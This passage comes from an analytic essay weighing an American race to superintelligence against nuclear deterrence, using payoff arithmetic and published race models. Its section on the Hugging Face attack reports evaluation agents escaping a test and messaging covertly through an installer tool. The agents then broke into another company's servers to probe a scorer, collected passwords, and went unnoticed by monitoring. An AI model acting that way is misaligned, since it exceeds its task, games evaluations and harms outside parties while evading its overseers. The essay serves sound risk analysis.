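That choice can reverse if deterrence survives. Suppose a safe Chinese win would be only 30 percent as bad for the United States as a disaster, and China's ASI would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. The expected harm from holding back is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 7 percent of a disaster, against 10 percent for building. With the other numbers unchanged, holding back is better whenever a safe Chinese win is less than about 44 percent as bad as a disaster. The example leaves out the benefits of ASI, which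 favour building, and the chance that American restraint would make China less likely to build.

### Preventive war

A state fights a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Katzke and Futerman think a rival that expected ASI to disarm it might attack American data centres and chip factories. The rival might use only conventional weapons or cyberattacks and hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

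In their view, a leader can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand ASI, don't notice the project or think they can still win. None of these conditions helps the case for racing much. Rivals that don't understand ASI aren't racing to build it, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. Rivals that think they can win are probably close behind, so the leader has little time to spare for safety.

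The laggard has little reason to launch such an attack if it expects its arsenal to survive. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, and the laggard considers being disarmed as bad as a nuclear war. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the project will disarm it, attacking lowers that chance by 30 percentage points, so it might accept up to a 30 percent chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If it sees only a 5 percent chance of being disarmed, it should accept no more than 3 percent. Few governments would expect bombing a nuclear power's most valuable factories to carry so little risk. But a laggard that wrongly fears being disarmed could still cause a war.

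Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack even if the danger were real. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Past cases partly support these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

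A war over Taiwan is harder to rule out because it doesn't require anyone to fear being disarmed. If Beijing expected American drones to make Taiwan impossible to conquer within five years, it would have a reason to attack sooner. Taiwan's chip factories raise the stakes further. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

### Crises and false alarms

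A nuclear war can start without anyone choosing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could make a crisis more dangerous. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and the risk of nuclear escalation would rise if the victim used or threatened military force to stop them. Better intelligence could expose missile launchers, or appear to. Officials with only minutes to decide could also lean on AI advice.

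Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, and no human officials took part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that AI advice might make decisions more reliable.

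Secure arsenals reduce this danger, because a government confident that its submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was false. A commander who feared that AI could destroy the whole Soviet arsenal would have been under more pressure to act on the warning.

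A race makes it harder to keep that confidence. Rendall and colleagues note that tests of an AI system's abilities are often misleading, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A hidden cyberattack could also leave one of them weaker than it knew. A government falling behind might adopt automatic launch systems, despite recent assurances from several countries that humans will stay in control.

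A small increase in the risk of accidental nuclear war matters if it lasts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance is 0.5 percent a year, which adds up to about 22 percent over fifty years. If hasty automation doubled the annual chance, the total would be about 39 percent. The country that won the race would share this higher risk with the country that lost.

### Why a race makes it harder to keep control

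Developers train an AI system by rewarding results rather than writing its goals line by line, and a capable system often finds ways to earn the reward that its developers did not intend. They may also reward the right behaviour without learning why the system produced it, so the system may behave differently in a new situation. Testing doesn't reliably show how it will behave, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues stress that such a system could harm people without hating them. It might use resources that people need, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more power.

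Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain the effect of racing. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI is below the level it knows how to handle. If tests show the developer is about to cross that level, it has to stop or slow down. Stopping or slowing down is hardest for a developer in a race, so its safety tests lose much of their value.

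Some advocates of racing answer that researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by working with it, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, but they argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner expects a leader to pause for safety, but the pause would be short if the lead were only six months. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington would have to want to pause, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

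Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They believe that solving the technical control problem would by itself remove only one of the five, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals.

| Catastrophe | Does it depend on AI that can disarm a nuclear rival? |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals takes over | No |
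| A group uses obedient AI to seize power | Only for power over nuclear-armed rivals |
| Preventive war | Mostly |
| Many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse | No |
| People gradually hand over control to AI | No |

Their conclusion does not directly apply to a world in which deterrence survives. They define racing as a contest for a decisive strategic advantage, and write that without such an advantage, losing "loses much of its anticipated horror." They also take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

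Their payoff tables show how much the prize matters. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They say racing is then no longer the dominant choice, but a country still never does worse by racing. Holding back is better, if the rival also holds back, only after they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, mainly for the benefits of cooperation.

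Surviving deterrence would also raise the payoff for holding back alone, which they leave at 0. If a country that held back alone could keep its territory and government, the payoff might be 1.5. Holding back would then be better even against a rival that raced, since mutual racing is worth only 1. The 1.5 is invented, and they warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so this shows only that the result is possible.

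### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in a tool for installing software. About 1,200 agents went on to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.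 They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

The agents had already worked out how to generate the codes. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never made the check they expected, so the attack did not improve their scores. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

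OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the message board activity was, and the tests resumed once staff had fixed the faults they found. The main attack began on July 11, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. These accounts don't prove that competition with China caused the mistakes, but a race would put more developers under pressure to restart before they understood a problem.

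Rendall and colleagues cite this incident and an AISI incident report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles the prediction that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Nuclear deterrence was irrelevant because OpenAI's safeguards failed against its own software and the victim was another American company.

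The incident is much weaker evidence of a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigation was also limited because OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, and because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the records.

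The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack. That may be true, but a developer in a race will run its most capable models internally before releasing them.

It is still unclear how far such agents would go in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have been willing to do something worse. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and warned that it might be the last. That is a personal judgment about future systems, and the July records can't confirm it.

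### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second possibility is part of the first and can't be more likely, so the wording of the questions clearly affects the answers. Rendall and colleagues add that 40 percent of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

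Professional forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimates much. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

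All these estimates predate the events of 2026, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a year or two, but that skill may not carry over to questions about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, they put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't prove that they also underestimated the danger, but faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which makes a catastrophe harder to avoid.

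Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in detail that the risk is small in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, which would give people time to find faults. They think companies can limit an AI system's power with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They also doubt that competition always damages safety. For example, Uber and Cruise gave up on self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo grew.

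The car example is less reassuring about a race between governments, because customers, courts and regulators could not punish a secret national project the way they can punish a careless car company. The Hugging Face attack also shows that monitoring can fail for more than a week at a leading company. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an AI system needs access and resources to do great harm, and that people can limit both.

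Rendall and colleagues respond to Fearon, who asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that humans cannot conceive of. They read the question as a reason for discounting the threat, and reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. But they don't claim that a catastrophe is certain, and quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

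Even these rough estimates matter when the prize is small. In the earlier example, W was 0.3 and racing was worth about 0.06 before any added danger. If a disaster is worth −1, each extra percentage point of risk lowers that value by nearly 0.02, because it replaces an outcome worth 0.7 or 1 with one worth −1. Racing stops being worthwhile once it adds a little more than three points. If racing doubled the risk, it would still be worthwhile if the risk without a race were 0.38 percent, but not if it were 5 percent. The surveys don't separate a world with a race from one without, so we can't tell from them how much risk racing adds.

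## Put the smaller prize into the race models

The sums so far treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. In a real race each side reacts to the other, and a country may take a risk only because it expects its rival to. Several researchers have written small mathematical models of this, nearly all of which include some measure of how much better it is to win than to lose. A country that keeps its nuclear deterrent loses less by coming second, so a surviving deterrent should act like a lower W. This is an extra assumption that the researchers did not make, and the results below depend on it.

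### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

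A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 minus its *enmity*. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies, which can have a high enmity without hating their rivals. Enmity therefore measures the same thing as W, so W can stand for it here.

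Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − W). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/W. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/W, or 1 if Δ is larger than W.

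With a lead of 0.15 and W at 1, the leader's safety level is 0.15. Lowering W to 0.3 raises the safety level to 0.5. If the lead and W are both 0.3, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which the teams know less. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, both choose μ/2W. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by 1 + W. In both cases the answer is capped at 1. With μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

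| What the two teams know | W = 1 | W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 49% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 27% |

These percentages are high because the model assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The smaller prize still lowers the risk in every row.

Adding teams raises the risk again. If five teams know nothing about capabilities, each takes 20 percent of full precautions when W is 1, and the risk is 80 percent. At W = 0.3 the risk falls to 33 percent, so a smaller prize still helps, but it no longer removes the danger as it did with two teams.

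*Racing to the precipice* claims that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, while a team that knows nothing has an even chance of already being ahead, so it has little reason to gamble. The table supports this claim when W is 1, although learning the rival's capability adds no further risk. When W is 0.3, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful and still win. So if the prize is small, openness about progress may do more good than harm.

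*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, takes up the same question. Abraham, Kavner and Moon cite it in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) as evidence that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Uncertainty about the outcome also matters. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the faster team always wins, so a tiny cut in precautions can decide a close race. If luck also plays a part, the same cut only slightly improves a team's chance of winning.

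The model's one serious gap for this question is that a disaster is worth 0, which is no worse than losing when W is 1. If a disaster is worth −C instead, the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + C)/W, so halving the prize raises safety as much as doubling 1 + C.

### When a state would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) builds a model of two states developing ASI around this cost. It is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the algebra is simple enough to check and it holds up.

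Each state either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85), and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster harms each state by C, whichever state caused it. Pausing here means taking the greatest care rather than stopping for good, since one state still wins even if both pause.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. In practice, σ (sigma) measures how much luck there is in the race, because one state always wins in the model. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as uncertainty about whether and when ASI is possible. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost equal to a lead of 0.15. With σ at 0.1, a racer has about an 82 percent chance of beating an equally capable state that pauses.

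Suppose the two states are equal and C is 1, so a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good. One state's expected payoffs are:

| Its choice | W = 1, rival pauses | W = 1, rival races | W = 0.3, rival pauses | W = 0.3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

When W is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to pause doesn't change the choice. Both states would still prefer both pausing (0.50 each) to both racing (0.28 each), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When W is 0.3, it is a trust game, in which pausing is better if the rival pauses and racing is slightly better if the rival races. Pausing is then the better choice if the state sees more than about a 15 percent chance that its rival will pause.

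C was 1 in that example, and the result changes with it. Each state has two thresholds. Above its *cooperation threshold* it pauses if its rival pauses, and above its *unilateral threshold* it pauses even if its rival races. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. The thresholds are:

- Cooperation: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × *r* − 1
- Unilateral: C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × *r* − 1

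With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. For equal rivals *r* is 0.5, so at W = 1 the cooperation threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. The unilateral threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or 8.86. The table also includes results for a capability gap of 0.1, which is two thirds of the boost a state gets by racing against one that pauses.

| State | W | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
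|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| Equal rivals | 0.3 | Any C | C above 1.96 |
| Leader | 1 | C above 0.39 | C above 4.31 |
| Leader | 0.3 | Any C | C above 0.59 |
| Laggard | 1 | C above 2.79 | C above 13.42 |
| Laggard | 0.3 | C above 0.14 | C above 3.33 |

"Any C" means the formula gives a number below 0. For equal rivals at W = 0.3, mutual restraint is therefore stable however mild the disaster would be. But if C is below 1.96, mutual racing is also stable, so two countries that are already racing could keep racing even though both would rather stop. Whether a government would put C above 1.96 depends on the disaster it imagines. Almost any sensible figure for human extinction is far higher, but the figure for a bad accident followed by recovery could easily be lower.

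The laggard needs a higher C than the leader because it gives up more by pausing. If both states pause, the laggard has a 27 percent chance of winning. Racing against a leader that pauses would raise that to 62 percent. The leader would raise its chance from 73 to 92 percent by racing, a smaller gain for the same 15 percent risk.

A gap therefore makes mutual restraint harder to set up but mutual racing easier to end. At W = 1, mutual restraint is stable only when C is above 2.79, versus 1.59 for equal rivals. But once C passes 4.31, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. At W = 0.3, that threshold is 0.59. The United States is ahead today, so on these numbers it could end the race by holding back first, as long as China puts C above 0.14 and sees the prize as small.

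Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations: both states race ("Preemption"), both pause ("Safe Harmony"), either of these outcomes is stable ("Trust"), or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it ("Subversion"). With these settings, Subversion requires a gap of more than about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, it happens when C is between 1.35 and 3.56 if W is 1, but only when C is below 0.37 if W is 0.3. A smaller prize therefore leaves a much narrower range of C in which a laggard can exploit a careful leader.

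They note that their finding on the prize agrees with earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. These are weak evidence of what a government would do in a race, since a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. The American pledge at the Bletchley summit in 2023 didn't stop the next administration from making AI dominance its goal.

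### How much the settings matter

The thresholds depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, luck matters more and speed matters less. For equal rivals at W = 1, the cooperation threshold then falls from 1.59 to 0.76 and the unilateral threshold from 8.86 to 2.16. At W = 0.3 both are below 0, so racing is never the better choice. If σ is 0.05, the cooperation threshold at W = 0.3 is still below 0, but the unilateral threshold rises to about 15. At W = 0.3, mutual restraint is stable for all three values of σ, but the difficulty of escaping a race varies widely.

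The link between risk and speed matters even more. In the model, a racer that accepts a 15 percent risk gains a boost of 0.15, and one that accepts a 1 percent risk gains only 0.01. This makes sense if countries speed up only by skipping precautions, but they can also spend more on chips and electricity, which might add little risk. If a racer could get the whole boost of 0.15 while adding only a 1 percent risk, the cooperation threshold would be about 10.7 at W = 0.3 and about 38 at W = 1. A smaller prize still makes restraint easier, but someone who thinks speed is nearly free of risk will want to race even for a modest prize. The case for restraint therefore also needs some evidence that speed is dangerous.

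Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The states in their model choose once, though real governments could change course every year. Both states agree on C. The race also ends when one state wins, so the laggard never builds a dangerous system afterwards. If it did, the leader's care would protect the world less than the model implies.

### Two models from RAND

Abraham and colleagues use a simpler model. Reaching AGI first is worth A and coming second is worth B, so A − B corresponds to W. Each country develops AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated one. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared expected loss *c*. Because *c* already allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong, it is much smaller than C.

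The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) and a trust game if *c* is greater. If *x* is 0.18, as in the example from Roussel and colleagues, the threshold for *c* is 0.32 at W = 1 and about 0.10 at W = 0.3. A 15 percent chance of losing something worth 1 is an expected loss of 0.15, which makes mutual restraint stable for the small prize but not the large one.

Mutual racing, however, is stable at every value of *c*. Both countries bear the shared cost as soon as either accelerates, so if one accelerates, the other can't reduce *c* by holding back and only lowers its own chance of coming first. Roussel and colleagues reach a different answer because, in their model, a careful state might win anyway and build a safe system.

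If coming second is better than coming first, as it could be for a fast follower, then B is larger than A in RAND's model, and holding back is best whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues mention that a second-mover advantage would change the game, but they don't analyze how.

Another version of the model has many rounds. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the game. If it doesn't, each country earns a return on the AI it has built so far. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round and *c* is 0.15. At W = 1, restraint is stable only if countries each earn at least 0.019 more per round by holding back together than by racing alone. At W = 0.3, restraint is stable even if racing alone earns a country up to 0.006 more per round. These margins are tiny, and a country that pulls ahead will probably sell more AI than one that holds back. When AGI is still many rounds away,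 the everyday profits from better products can outweigh both the prize and the disaster.

Countries can do better if they punish cheating. In the version that Abraham and colleagues study, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this works as long as both countries are better off holding back than racing. The country that was cheated must still be able to hurt the one that cheated, which a secure arsenal helps to guarantee, and each must be able to see what the other is doing.

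The other RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to limit the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible only after Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

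If arsenals survive, the wonder weapons give much less advantage and a preemptive strike becomes far less tempting. But the countries in Root's model already sabotage each other before wonder weapons or preemptive strikes are added, so the original rivalry would remain even if the military prize were smaller, and W is not the only thing that matters. Repetition also makes things worse in Root's model, though it can support cooperation in the model of Abraham and colleagues, so it doesn't guarantee restraint.

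### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse disaster does nothing to slow a race. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, and either could go first. The total value of AGI is V, of which the follower gets a share *z*, and the leader pays a cost I to deploy. Tan's letters differ, but in the notation used so far the payoffs are:

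- Leader: (1 − *z*)sV − (1 − s)C − I
- Follower: *z*sV − (1 − s)C

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − s)C, is the same in both lines because an uncontrolled AI harms both countries whoever deployed it. It therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever (1 − 2*z*)sV is larger than I.

If V is 1, s is 0.85, C is 10, I is 0.1 and the winner takes everything (*z* = 0), the leader's expected payoff is −0.75 and the follower's is −1.5. Both expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed AGI, but going first is still better than coming second. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the *suicide region* and shows that it widens as C grows. If C were 20, both countries would expect to lose more, but the leader would still be 0.75 better off than the follower.

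Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system. Roussel and colleagues would expect the opposite, since an accident that raised both governments' estimates of C could push them over their thresholds. The two models therefore make opposite predictions about how Washington and Beijing would react to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

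Tan also explains why nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that doesn't launch a first strike normally survives, so the harm from nuclear war counts only against attacking, and greater harm makes attacking less attractive. Tan writes that the AGI race has no credible second strike because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. A short version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that the logic of mutual destruction "dissolves" for this reason.

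That is the nuclear premise again, which Tan assumes without testing. If the loser's arsenal survives, *z* should be well above 0. If W is 0.3, a safe loss is worth 70 percent of a safe win, as when the follower gets about 41 percent of V and the leader 59 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader's payoff is −1.10 and the follower's is −1.15. C still cancels out, but the advantage of going first falls from 0.75 to 0.05. The advantage disappears if W is below about 0.21.

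One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, for instance through a *windfall clause*, in which the winner promises to distribute part of its gains. By Tan's formula, closing the suicide region at every value of V in this example would take a follower's share of about 48 percent. If deterrence survives, it has much of the same effect as sharing the prize, and the follower doesn't have to trust the winner to keep a promise.

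### Where the disagreement comes from

Tan compares going first with coming second and leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. In the example that outcome is worth 0 to both, which is better than −0.75. A country that was sure its rival would wait should wait too, so the suicide region contains a trust game. When *z* is 0, waiting is better if the country thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to wait. When *z* is 0.41, about 4 percent is enough.

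Tan would reply that the race is already under way, so each country should assume the other will accelerate. Tan's paper contrasts this with the work of Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins. Tan's assumption is about what governments expect of each other, and it doesn't follow from the payoffs. It would fairly describe two countries that were weeks from deployment and could not inspect each other's laboratories. It fits 2026 less well, because China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence.

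*Racing to the precipice* and the models of Roussel, Abraham and Tan also assume that a disaster harms both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which the danger falls only on the player who develops unsafely, so a bigger risk gives that player a reason to be careful even if the other is not. If the maximum risk of failure is below about 52 percent, only unsafe development is stable, and if it is above about 92 percent, only safe development is. Both are stable in between. The percentages are this high because the unsafe player can lose only its winnings, and the prize for overtaking a careful rival is roughly twice what two careful players would each earn. The paper's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development also matches the higher thresholds for a laggard.

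The models also differ in what a pause gives up. Roussel and colleagues assume that someone still builds safe ASI after a pause, so pausing only delays it. At W = 0.3 and C = 1, pausing together was worth 0.85 and racing against a careful rival was worth 0.70. If delays to cures and growth lowered the value of pausing together by more than 0.15, racing would again be worth more.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, takes the opposite view of a pause. It assumes that if nobody builds ASI, nothing happens and everyone gets 0. Building alone is then a mistake if the chance of disaster exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a mistake once the chance exceeds 10 percent. The post uses this to answer the commentator Hunter Ash, who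 argued that restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. That figure would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning was good.

This formula leaves out how bad it is to lose, so surviving deterrence helps here only by reducing what the winner can take. It can even make racing look better to both sides. The post mentions in a footnote that both sides prefer a race to a halt if losing hurts less than winning helps and the risk is very low. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −0.3 and disaster −9. Two equal rivals would then rather race than have no ASI if the risk were below about 4 percent. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent and expects its arsenal to survive might reasonably prefer two careful programmes to a ban. It might prefer a ban to no agreement only if it thought the danger was much greater.

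The answer can also change when firms can adjust their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed at every moment, while safety research advances in the background. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can both be equilibria. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. The size of the danger matters in this model, unlike in Tan's, because a firm that slows down now can lower the risk it will face later. But even very fast safety research doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, so researchers can't rely on it to end a race.

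A smaller prize hardly weakens one reason to race, which is that each country may believe its own system would be safer than its rival's. The basic version of Tan's model leaves this out by assuming that both countries are equally safe. Tan calls the extra reason to go first the "saviour premium", and cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified their work this way. The premium is C multiplied by the difference in safety, so it grows as the feared disaster gets worse. In the example with the smaller prize, suppose a government thinks its own AI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. The advantage of going first rises from 0.05 to 0.57, and waiting is better only if the chance that the rival will wait is above about 34 percent, instead of 4 percent. Both governments can believe that their own AI is safer, but at least one of them would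 be wrong.

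## Allow for the chance that deterrence fails

Every calculation that sets W at 0.3 assumes that the country that comes second can still retaliate, and nobody can guarantee that. Specialists can explain why today's methods of finding submarines fail, but they can't rule out that a much more capable AI would invent one that works. If AI did defeat nuclear deterrence, the country that came second would be at the winner's mercy and might never get another chance. The insurance argument for racing is that a country should therefore race even if q, the probability that AI destroys the loser's second-strike capability, is small, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

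Unlike buying home insurance, racing raises the chance of an AI disaster, which could be as permanent as defeat. The q needed to justify racing therefore depends on how much risk racing adds. In the earlier example, racing raises the chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent. Suppose W is 0.3 if deterrence survives and 1 if it fails. If a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1) and racing adds three percentage points of risk, racing is worthwhile even when q is 0. If it adds five points, q has to be above about 22 percent. If a disaster is ten times as bad (C = 10), q has to be above about 34 percent to justify adding even one point.

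The argument is stronger if a government thinks that being disarmed and dominated would be as bad as an AI disaster. If C is 1, W is then 2 in the world where deterrence fails, which is off the usual scale. Racing that adds five percentage points of risk is then worthwhile if q is at least about 9 percent, which is a low threshold.

Fearon objects to arguments that rest only on what AGI might do. If it might do anything that physics allows, no precaution is enough. He thinks the rational response would be to destroy all AGI research, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with such powers. The insurance argument therefore needs some evidence about q.

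### Finding every submarine and launcher

An attacker can try to escape retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons before they launch, by stopping the order to launch, or by shooting down the missiles in flight. AI could help with all three.

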